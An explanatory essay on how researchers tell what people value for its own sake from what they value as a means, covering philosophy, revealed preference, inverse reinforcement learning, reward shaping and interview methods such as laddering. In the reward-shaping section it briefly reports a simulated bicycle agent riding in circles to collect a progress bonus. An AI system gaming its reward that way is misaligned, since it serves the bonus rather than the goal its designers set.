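# Empirical methods for telling humans' intrinsic values from their instrumental ones

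## Ends, means and what would count as evidence

An end, or intrinsic value, is something a person values for its own sake; writers on AI also call it a terminal goal. A means, or instrumental value, is something a person values because of what they believe it leads to. Psychologists and economists study what people want in many ways, from watching what they buy to asking them several times a day how they feel, but nearly all of the evidence mixes ends with means. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has to separate the two, and that now includes AI systems that learn what people want from their choices.

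Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but eat vegetables because she believes they are healthier, and may even dislike their taste. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. If she is eating them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. She makes the same choice in both cases, so the assistant could not learn her reason by watching her repeat it.

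### Ends and means

The definition of a means turns on belief. Norva Lo, in the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, an online tutorial, says that you desire something as a means if you desire it because you believe it will promote some other end of yours. You desire it as an end if you desire it whether or not you believe that. Her exercise for students has a man called John who wants to visit Mary so that he can borrow her car. He does not know that the car is at the garage all weekend. Telling him would remove that reason for going, but he would still want to go, because he hopes to play with Mary's dog, whose company is one of the few things he wants for their own sake. (The dog died last week. He will be very upset.)

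A wish for a means should therefore change when the person learns something about its consequences. It should also transfer easily to substitutes. Any other car would suit John as well as Mary's would, but the same is probably not true of the dog. Most methods test for one of these two signs.

One thing can be both an end and a means. In *The Republic Book II*, Plato put health, sight and knowledge among the goods that people want both for their own sake and for their results. He put money-making among those that nobody would choose except for what it brings. Friendship belongs with health. Friends lend money and help carry furniture, but few people would say they want friends only for such help. John Stuart Mill saw money differently. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he grants that money is worth only what it will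 buy. But he observes that people often want to have it more than they want to use it, and that this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy decline.

It is usually better to ask how much someone would still want a thing without its consequences than to ask whether it is an end or a means.

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people must want some things for their own sake, because if they chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and desire would be "empty and vain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example: helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because that pleases them, and at some point the only answer left is that it just is good. Monroe Beardsley disagreed, holding that all value is extrinsic, and John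 Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another. This dispute matters less for empirical work than it seems to, because such work requires only that a particular person, at a particular time, wants some things without a further reason.

### Four uses of "intrinsic"

The literature uses the word "intrinsic" in at least four ways, and a finding about one is often no evidence about another.

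Alice's assistant needs to know what Alice values for its own sake, which is a fact about Alice. When moral philosophers call something intrinsically valuable, they more often mean that it is good in itself, whether or not anyone values it. G. E. Moore looked for such goods by imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and judging whether its existence would still be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a villain, also called John. His health is good for him, and one can say so without giving any further reason, yet one can also hold that his being healthy is bad, a judgement that no survey of what John wants could support or refute.

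Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers conflate two distinctions: one between ends and means, and another between things that have value in themselves and things that get their value from some other source. Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation shows why this matters in practice. A collector might treasure the pen for its own sake, and not for its resale price, because of its history. Moore's thought experiment, which considers a thing in isolation, removes that history, so it is the wrong tool for discovering a person's ends. A suitable test would exclude what the pen leads to but keep its history.

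The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, rather than because it leads to a separable outcome. The same activity can be motivated in either way. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) gives the example of reading a book, which a person may do for a reward or because the content interests her. Intrinsic motivation in this sense is narrower than valuing something for its own sake, because it covers only activities. A mother may want, for its own sake, that her children do well after her death, even though this is not an activity of hers and she will never enjoy it.

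The other psychological use concerns life goals. In self-determination theory, the research programme that grew out of Deci and Ryan's work, an intrinsic aspiration is a goal that fairly directly satisfies the basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to others). Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan (2019), in *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis*, list close relationships, helping the community, personal growth and physical health as typical intrinsic aspirations, and money, fame and an attractive image as typical extrinsic ones. Goals are classified by their content rather than by the person's reason for having them. Martela and colleagues acknowledge that a few goals, such as spirituality and pleasure, do not fit cleanly into either category.

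A man who would want to be famous even if fame brought him no money, influence or company values fame for its own sake. Whether fame is good in itself is a separate question for moral philosophers, though William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods includes honour and esteem. Valuing fame also differs from enjoying an activity, since he may hate the interviews that come with being famous. The psychologists' list of life goals classes fame as an extrinsic aspiration, but this doesn't show that he wants it as a means to something else. Similarly, the list classes health as intrinsic, but plenty of people might want it mainly so that they can keep working.

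### The counterfactual test

Aristotle also stated the test on which most empirical methods rely. He wrote that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for the sake of happiness, but also for their own sake, because "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". Applied to one person, the test is whether she would still want X if she believed that X led to nothing further.

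Nobody can strip away every consequence of anything. Researchers approximate the test in three ways, and Alice's dinner will do for all of them:

- Remove the consequence. Alice learns, and believes, that the vegetables on offer tonight will do nothing for her health. Does she still pick them?
- Hold the consequence fixed. The assistant offers her vegetables and an ice cream that is just as healthy, so that health cannot favour either.
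- Supply the consequence by another route. Alice gets the health she wants from somewhere else, a daily run for instance, and then chooses again.

Removing a consequence works only if the person believes it is gone. Holding it fixed works only if the researcher has picked the right consequence. If Alice eats vegetables to please her partner, the assistant learns very little from how she responds to a healthy ice cream. Supplying the consequence by another route works only if the person gets enough of it. If a bit more health would still be worth having after Alice's daily run, vegetables keep some of their value as a means.

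Some results are also more informative than others. If Alice switches to ice cream once the choice no longer affects her health, then vegetables were mostly a means for her. If she sticks with vegetables, she may like them, or she may be choosing them for some other consequence that nobody thought to remove, such as the price or her partner's approval. Researchers can rule out consequences one at a time, but they cannot show that they have ruled out all of them.

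The test can also miss real ends. Korsgaard's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may value the pan for its own sake, but only if it is useful. If it could no longer cook anything, she might stop caring about it, and the test would then wrongly class it as a mere means. Friendship raises a similar problem, because it is unclear what would be left to want in a friendship without everything it leads to, including comfort and company.

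Sometimes a pattern in what people pursue is enough to show, without an experiment, that they want something as a means. Aristotle noticed that people who seek honour want it from people of practical wisdom, who know them, and want it for their virtue. If they wanted only honour, anybody's would do. He inferred that they seek it to be assured of their own goodness. His reasoning is good, and it does not depend on the honour-seekers being able to explain themselves.

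### People who do not know their ends, and ends that change

If we run the test by simply asking Alice, she may not know the answer. Aristotle remarked that the same man will often identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. He is sincere both times, but whatever he lacks at the moment seems to matter most. An assistant that asked Alice in the week after a worrying blood test would hear a lot about health and might conclude that she hardly cares how food tastes. Asking her the counterfactual directly ("would you still eat them if they did nothing for you?") does not solve the problem, because she has to predict her own wishes in a situation she may never have been in.

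The other difficulty is that a means can become an end. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, leaving only a historical tie. He called this functional autonomy. A man who went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea years later, as a wealthy banker. A student takes a subject because the college requires it, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in it for life. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Such cases are everyday versions of the counterfactual test, since the banker now has another income and the workman is no longer rewarded for careful work, yet each still wants what he wanted before.

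Much of Allport's evidence is everyday observation, and the experiments he cites show that behaviour persists, which is not quite the same as showing that wanting does. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it when full. Rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time even after they had learned a shorter one. Allport also counts tics and phobias as motives that have become independent, but a man can be terrified of trains for decades without valuing anything about the fear. A habit that outlives its original reason may have become an end, but its persistence alone does not show that it has.

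Allport took up a different objection, which he associated with the psychologist William McDougall. If means turn into ends through practice, then the habits people have practised most should motivate them most. Yet hardly anybody walks or gets dressed for the love of it. Allport replied that a skill is motivating in itself only while it is unfinished. A child learning to walk and a new driver both practise the skill for its own sake, but once it is automatic it becomes merely a means again. Art, science and love are never finished, so they continue to motivate people. The reply fits his examples, but it is hard to tell when a pursuit is finished except by looking at whether people have lost interest in it.

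The term has since largely disappeared from psychology. An article from the Association for Psychological Science suggests this may be because the theories Allport was arguing against, psychoanalysis and stimulus–response theory, have themselves lost influence. The phenomenon he described is harder to dismiss. Mill had already described it for money, which he thought people first want as a means to happiness and later come to see as part of happiness. So Alice's original reason for eating vegetables is weak evidence about why she eats them now. She may have started on a doctor's advice and come to like them, and an assistant that had correctly worked out her reasons ten years ago would have to check again.

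### Reward and value in machine learning

Machine learning describes this distinction in terms of reward and value. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as possible. A reward function scores each state or action by how good it is in itself, ignoring what follows. A value function gives the total reward expected from a state onwards. In chess, if a player wants only to win, only the win carries reward. Capturing the opponent's queen carries none, but the position after the capture has high value because a win is now likely. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) use this example in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* to argue that even if a person keeps choosing lines of play that capture the queen, a system learning from those choices should still conclude that the person's only goal is to win.

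The counterfactual test, in these terms, is a way of getting at reward when the evidence is mostly about value. Some invented numbers for Alice show why that is hard:

| | Enjoyment now (reward) | Health later | Total (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice likes vegetables: vegetables | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Alice likes vegetables: ice cream | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alice wants health: vegetables | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Alice wants health: ice cream | 2 | 0 | 2 |

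The totals are 5 and 2 whichever Alice the assistant is dealing with, so anyone who chooses by totals will choose the same way.

Designers of AI systems could in principle write the reward function by hand, but this is notoriously difficult, and it tempts them to include their own ideas about means. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, which Marklund and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against rewarding subgoals, because the system may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. A common alternative is to learn the reward function from human feedback. People say which of two short examples of a system's behaviour they prefer. The designers then fit a reward function, called a reward model, to many such choices and train the system to score well on it.

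Fitting the model requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized, is that a person adds up the reward within each example and tends to pick the one with the higher total. The larger the difference, the more reliably they pick it. Under the standard formula, a difference of 3 points means they pick it about 95% of the time. This assumption ignores that people also consider what might happen after the example ends.

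Suppose the Alice who wants health chooses by her totals. She picks vegetables about 95% of the time, and a reward model that ignores the future can fit these choices only by scoring vegetables 3 points above ice cream, although she enjoys them 3 points less. Marklund and colleagues call mixing reward with value in this way "conflation", and prove that under certain conditions the standard method learns value instead of reward. An assistant trained on such a model would serve Alice vegetables more and more often, and would have no incentive to look for the healthier ice cream.

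## What observed choices can and cannot show

Economists have mostly tried to learn what people want by watching what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the method in papers of 1938 and 1948, and economists now call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. If she buys the second on another day when she can afford both, no stable ranking of the baskets explains her choices.

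Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that made no guesses about the shopper's mind, so it leaves out her reasons for buying. A grocer can predict how many vegetables Alice will buy next week without knowing why she buys them, but an assistant deciding what to cook for her needs to know why.

The method's main strength is that people have to give something up when they choose. Anyone can say in a survey that she cares about wildlife, but a donation leaves her with less money for other things. Records of choices also exist in huge quantities, from supermarket receipts to clicks on a video platform. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences. It describes a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on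 those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Amartya Sen argued that one choice can fit many motives. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got. The first boy might have taken the small apple out of politeness or because he preferred it, and an observer could not tell which from the choice alone.

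A boy who chooses the smaller of two apples may like small apples, enjoy seeing his friend eat the large one, or just think it rude to grab the large one. If he is instead left with the small apple without getting to choose, he has much to complain about only in the last case. We can therefore learn more about his ends from whether he is annoyed than from which apple he would have chosen.

### Ends and beliefs come together

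Choices also depend on what people believe. Suppose John sets off to see Mary so that he can borrow her car and play with her dog, not knowing that the car is at the garage and the dog is dead. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the facts, which they call rational expectations. An observer who assumed this would think John knows that the car and dog aren't there, and would wrongly conclude that he is going for the pleasure of seeing Mary rather than as a means to something else.

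Rawat and Rust explain why some such assumption is hard to avoid. They describe a person by her reward function, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The observer sees only how often she takes each action in each situation. By their count, in a world with three situations and two actions, the observer has to infer 22 unknown numbers from 3 observed ones.

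So the observer has to know part of the answer already. If the goal is obvious, choices can reveal beliefs. Professional tennis players, for example, can safely be assumed to want to win the game, so work cited by Rawat and Rust uses where they serve to infer how likely they think each serve is to succeed. But even when the goal is known, choices may not reveal beliefs fully. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) points out that two models of the world can lead to exactly the same actions but different predictions about what happens next.

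For finding ends, the researcher needs the reverse: solid knowledge of what people believe. Observed choices alone rarely provide it.

### The gym and the pill

Suppose the observer knows what a person believes, and the person always takes her best option. Computer scientists call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, under assumptions like these, inverse reinforcement learning. Even then, the reward function is usually not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data could determine it.

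Suppose someone at home can either stay there or go to the gym, and from the gym she always goes on to good health. Health is the only thing she wants for its own sake, so the true reward is 10 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. Her discount factor is 0.9. She reaches health one step after the gym, so the return (total discounted reward) from leaving home is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The return from staying at home is 0.

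Two other reward functions explain her trip equally well. The first comes from a recipe called potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then, for each move from s to a next state s′, replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Set Φ(gym) = 5 and every other potential to 0. Reaching the gym now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and going on to health earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before.

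The second gives 5 for reaching the gym and 5 for reaching health, so the return is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and she still goes.

Then somebody invents a pill that takes her straight from home to health.

| Reward function | Reaching the gym | Gym to health | Return by the gym | Return by the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Shaped | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 for each | 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |

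She would take the pill. The shaped function also scores the pill higher, but the function that awards 5 for each scores the gym much higher. An assistant that had learned the second function would keep booking gym sessions for someone who would be glad to stop going.

Shaping cannot change how she ranks the options open to her in a state, because it shifts the value of each by the same amount. She gains a state's potential when she enters it and loses it when she leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel. Over a whole route, all that remains is minus the potential of the state she started from, provided that the potential is zero where the route ends. This holds for any route, including those nobody has invented yet.

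Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result and its converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, any change that is not potential-based may lead to worse behaviour, unless one knows more about the environment. They were studying the bonuses that designers add to help a system learn faster. Such a bonus had gone wrong in an earlier experiment, where a system rewarded for progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus for ever.

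The woman would have the same opportunity if she could go home from the gym. Under the function that awards 5 for each, she would do better by walking in and out of the gym all day than by getting healthy. Under the shaped function, she loses 5 when she leaves for home, so a round trip earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

On the two steps of the original trip, the faulty function is a shaped version of the true reward. If home has a potential of −0.5 and the gym keeps its potential of 5, the formula yields exactly 5 for each step. But the same potentials would give the pill a reward of 10.5, and the faulty function gives it only 5. Nobody could have caught this error before the pill existed, because nobody had ever gone from home to health in one step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include this among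 the ambiguities they catalogue, because rewards for impossible moves can take any value without affecting behaviour.

They also give a general rule that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended use. By this rule, awarding 5 for each is fine for forecasting gym attendance in a world without pills, but bad for giving advice once pills exist. The shaped function is safe in any world for an assistant that plans ahead with it. But it is still no guide to what she values for its own sake, since anyone who read it as a list of her ends would count the gym as one, at 4.5.

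The bonus has to depend on where the person ends up. Suppose a function awards 4.5 for setting off to the gym, because setting off has always led there, and then the gym closes. The person would find the door locked but still receive 4.5, so according to the function she should set off again the next day. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant with a similar fault. Its training had mixed facts about its surroundings and body into the reward, and it failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A method that learned the reward and the shaping separately let the ant develop a new crawling gait. In theory, that separation is guaranteed only if the outcome of each action is certain and rewards depend on the state alone.

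### Which data would settle it

Watching the woman make the same trip for another year would not help tell her intrinsic values from her instrumental ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a very general class of problems, that behaviour in one fixed environment determines rewards only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

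It helps to separate the means from the end, as the counterfactual test does. The pill offers her another way to be healthy. If she takes it instead of going to the gym at 5, she did not value going for its own sake. If she keeps going, her reasons are still as unclear as Alice's would be if she stuck with vegetables.

According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The theorem covers rewards that depend on the situation and the action, but not on where the action leads. Changing the environment cannot rule out shaping that does depend on where the action leads, which is also why such shaping does not harm planning.

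The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous in another. In its example, a learner taught in the first of two environments recovers a reward that works in both, while a learner taught only in the second can fail in the first. Real life is often like the second environment, because the things people value tend to occur together. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues tried to infer how simulated travellers weighed different values on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and found that correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn.

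When researchers cannot change the environment, they can fix part of the reward by assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the whole set of reward functions that fit a given pattern of behaviour and shows how such an assumption picks out one of them. Rawat and Rust give an example close to the problem of ends and means. Readers of serialized fiction may pay for a dull episode because they hope that later ones will be better. To separate the pleasure of this episode from the hope of the next, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that a reader who gives up gets zero reward, both now and afterwards. That is plausible enough for a web serial, but Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

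Choices are also harder to interpret when several people interact, because what each person does depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering a player's exact reward can be impossible when the data come from a single fixed pair of strategies. It therefore aims only to find a reward function under which the player would respond to others in roughly the same way. Such a function is enough to predict her next move, but it may not show why she makes it.

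### Preferences or mistakes

Inferring people's values from their choices in this way assumes that they are good at getting what they want. A woman might pay for a gym membership but spend every evening on the sofa. She may prefer the sofa, or she may badly want to be fit but be very bad at making herself exercise. Observing her in more environments may not settle which is true, because she may have the same trouble in all of them.

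Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's wants (her reward function) into her actions, including all her biases and blind spots. An observer who knows neither her reward function nor her planner has to infer both from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function will fit that behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely.

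Preferring the simplest explanation does not get around this proof, although it usually gets scientists around similar ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the woman wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, she wants at each moment only to do what she is doing, with no thought for the future. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks whatever she hates most. Each takes little more than a description of her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter.

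If we explain a person's behaviour by saying that she wants only to do what she is doing, we mistake every means for an end, even tying her shoelaces. Econometricians know a milder version of this explanation. Rawat and Rust note that scoring each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it always fits her behaviour perfectly.

Simplicity also fails to rule out a reversed explanation, in which the woman wants the opposite of what she really wants and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, but an assistant that accepted it would consistently work against what she wants.

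It is less certain how simple the true explanation is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is far more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are full of arbitrary detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to include facts like that. The argument is persuasive, but the mirror image would be a problem even without it.

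They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these. People make such assumptions constantly and often agree on them. For example, most people would assume that the woman on the sofa is not trying to be unfit.

The result therefore shows that inferring preferences depends on the assumptions used, not that it is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and plenty of data will reveal much about what people prefer. The usual assumption, that people make random mistakes, accounts well for an occasional lazy evening. But if she stays on the sofa every night, a model that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she likes it there.

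### When the act of choosing matters

Sen's boy would have taken the small apple, but he was annoyed to end up with it. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study a similar case from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she could not bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes somebody else would decide and give her all the money.

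Suppose a woman is dividing money between herself and someone else. She wants all of it but doesn't want to be responsible for getting it, so she splits it equally. An experimenter might try to find out what she wants by offering to let a third party decide, after telling her that the third party will give her everything. But accepting the offer would also make her responsible, so she declines it and still splits the money equally. No choice that anyone could offer her will reveal that she wants all the money, because she would be responsible for getting it if she chose any option that gave it to her.

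The first version of the paper has a formula that shows why. Bernheim and colleagues suppose that each outcome x has an intrinsic value to Norma, u(x), and a degree of virtue, v(x). When she chooses, she gets u(x) minus a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous option available. When someone else assigns the outcome and she has no alternative, there is no penalty. Here are some invented numbers for Norma and for Nora, who really does like equal splits:

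| | u (equal split) | v (equal split) | u (everything) | v (everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Nora | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Choices depend only on the sum of u and v. For both women, that sum is 14 for the equal split and 10 for taking everything, so both split the money. If someone else decides, Nora is still better off with the equal split, by 14 to 10, but Norma is better off getting everything, by 10 to 6.

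A person who chooses an outcome also feels guilt, pride or anxiety about having chosen it, so the outcome she chooses is not comparable with the same outcome when it simply arrives. Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. Economists have tried to avoid it by letting people choose between menus, for instance by paying to avoid a situation in which someone will ask them to share. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this approach works only if we assume that choices between menus carry no such feelings, at least at some level, and that data from the menus cannot test this assumption.

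This is a serious problem for AI assistants, because an assistant that decides on someone's behalf is in the same position as Norma's third party. If it copies the choices she makes for herself, it will split the money.

As a remedy, Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with reports of feelings. People first rate how each option makes, or would make, them feel. The researchers then use actual choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feeling. Finally, they collect the same ratings for cases where somebody else decides, and apply the weights to those ratings. If Norma's choices show that she puts a large negative weight on guilt, and she feels guilty only when she is the one choosing, the researchers can discover that she would like someone to hand her the money.

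In an online study, 2,740 people divided a few dollars with a stranger and rated seven things, including guilt, pride and happiness. In the first game, they could keep $2 and give the stranger $0.50, or keep $4 and give nothing, and 32% chose the fairer split. In the last game, they could keep $2 and give $2, or keep $2.50 and give nothing, and 83% chose the fairer split.

Participants also received the same divisions from a computer, without being told of any alternative. They valued a selfish division $1.03 more on average when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves, and a fairer division $0.37 more. (Studies of the value of deciding for oneself, which mostly rely on choices between menus, have tended to find the opposite.) Choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from the fairer division by about $0.80 on average, a large amount given that the largest prize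 in these games was $4.

The method passed some demanding checks. When weights were estimated from games in which people could opt out of sharing, they predicted choices well in games without that option. But some of the difference came from not knowing the alternatives. When the computer's menu was visible, the gap for the fairer divisions fell to $0.17, which could easily have been chance, though the gap for the selfish ones was still $0.76.

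The remedy has a more basic limitation as a way to find out what people value for its own sake, because it assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Bernheim and colleagues state this assumption openly and accept that it rules out caring about things one will never be aware of. If a mother wants her children to do well after her death, the method counts only the comfort that the thought gives her now. It can separate the guilt of choosing from the pleasure of having the money, but only because it assumes from the start that all ends are mental states.

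## Asking people what they value for its own sake

Choices do not show people's reasons, so researchers often ask for them. Psychologists and market researchers have done this for decades, but their questions differ in how directly they address what people value for its own sake. Some researchers ask only how important something is to a person. Others ask why it is important, or whether the person would still want it if it led to nothing else.

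### Terminal and instrumental values

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach wrote one of the best-known questionnaires on values. *Values Theory and Research*, an encyclopedia article, describes it as two sets of 18 items. One set contains "terminal values", such as freedom, equality, peace and salvation, and the other contains "instrumental values", such as politeness, honesty and obedience. People rank the items in each set by how important they are as guiding principles in their lives.

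The names suggest ends and means, but Rokeach was separating states of existence from ways of behaving. His 1973 definition, which Cheng (2010) quotes in *Developing a meta-inventory of human values*, covers both: a value is a lasting belief that a way of behaving or a state of existence is preferable to its opposite. Either can be an end or a means. Plenty of people would stay honest even if a lie would pay, so they value honesty at least partly for its own sake. Someone else may want freedom mainly because it lets her earn a better living. She could rank it first without anybody finding out, because the questionnaire has no place for reasons. (The Aspiration Index, a later questionnaire about life goals, also sorts goals by their content.)

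The psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested whether Rokeach's split appears in how people rate values. For *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he collected ratings of 56 values from 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them teachers and students. He phrased 30 of the values as nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and 26 as adjectives, like the instrumental ones. For each of his 97 samples he drew a map, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The nouns and adjectives did not end up in different parts of the maps, which they should have done if people thought of states and behaviour as different kinds of thing. "Helpful" and "honest", for instance, usually landed in the same region as "true friendship".

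Schwartz had earlier found the opposite. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), he and Wolfgang Bilsky reported that the split distinguished values in every sample they studied. He later attributed this result to the use of separate lists, because people can use a rating scale differently from one list to the next. In the new survey, people chose their most and least important values on each list before rating the rest. This kept their use of the scale steady, and the split disappeared. When Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 16 values in both grammatical forms, they gave the two versions almost the same ratings.

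So Schwartz dropped the distinction and defined values as goals. He also rejected it on conceptual grounds, because someone who thinks it is important to be helpful treats helpfulness as a state worth bringing about, and any terminal value can be a means to another.

His results are good evidence that Rokeach's lists do not differ in any way that matters to the people answering. But this doesn't imply that people fail to distinguish ends from means, because nobody had asked the respondents to make that distinction. He also found that the value "healthy" appeared in quite different parts of the map in different samples. This minor finding may be more relevant here, because it might mean that people want health for different reasons.

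### Laddering

Market researchers needed the reasons because they wanted to know what to put in advertisements. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed that people choose products for their attributes, care about the attributes because of their consequences, and care about the consequences because of their values. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman 1988) describes the interview technique that goes with this theory, called laddering. The interviewer might show a respondent the names of three drinks and ask how two of them are alike but different from the third. He then asks which side of that difference she prefers, why it is important to her, why that answer is important, and so on. The whole interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes.

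One woman in a study of salty snacks produced this ladder:

flavoured chips → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

A shop's records would suggest that she likes strong flavours, but her ladder suggests that she buys strongly flavoured chips because she believes they help her stop eating. Small packets of plain chips might therefore suit her just as well. Observed choices rarely reveal such beliefs.

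It is much less clear that self-esteem is an end for her. The interviewer could have asked why that mattered too, and she might have said that it makes her less nervous at work. Reynolds and Gutman have interviewers classify each answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value, and try to reach the level of values. But this classification tests how abstract an answer is, and someone can want a very concrete thing for its own sake.

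Another of their interviews shows the problem. A man said that he liked a wine cooler after work for its full-bodied taste. When pressed on why a satisfying drink mattered, he said that he just enjoyed it. That is roughly how anyone would describe an end, but the interviewer treated it as a block and asked what he would drink if he had no coolers. He said he would drink a light beer, but that he finds it hard to stop drinking beer and then falls asleep before he can talk to his wife. The finished ladder ends at "good family life" and leaves out his enjoyment. The interviewer had learned why the man prefers coolers to beer, but not why he wants a satisfying drink.

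Asking why something is important implies that there is a further reason, and a cooperative person will usually find one. Laddering is therefore likely to miss simple ends, such as liking the taste of something.

Other researchers stop asking when the respondent runs out of answers. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, interviewed 31 Ugandan farmers about where they got their banana plants and kept asking until each farmer had no further answer. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study of programmers, relies on the interviewer to notice when the questions have reached an "end". But people also run out of answers because they have never thought about the matter, would rather not discuss it, or want the interview to be over.

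In the best direct test of laddering, *Snakes versus ladders*, Neimeyer et al. (2001) interviewed 103 university students. The students rated the ideas higher up their ladders as more important than those lower down, but took longer to produce them and found them harder to put into words. Neimeyer et al. count all three results in the method's favour, and they do suggest that the questions lead to deeper ideas. However, if higher ideas are harder to put into words, some ladders will end only because people can't express the next idea. Importance is also a poor sign that something is valued for its own sake, since most people would rate even having an income as very important.

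A value missing from a ladder is also hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who use little pesticide. One group says this saves money and is better for their health, while the other mentions only the money. The second group may care less about health, or may not know that pesticides can harm it. If they don't know, they could value health for its own sake as much as the first group does.

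Researchers usually combine the ladders into a map. They count how often one answer leads to another across all respondents and keep the more frequent links, typically those that appear at least three to five times among 50 or 60 people. As Reynolds and Gutman point out, a chain can appear on the map even if no respondent gave all of it. For example, one person may say that a filling drink makes her drink less, and another that drinking less helps him socialize, so the map can connect filling drinks to socializing. An advertiser can still use such a map, but an AI assistant that relied on it could attribute to one user a chain of reasons taken from several other people.

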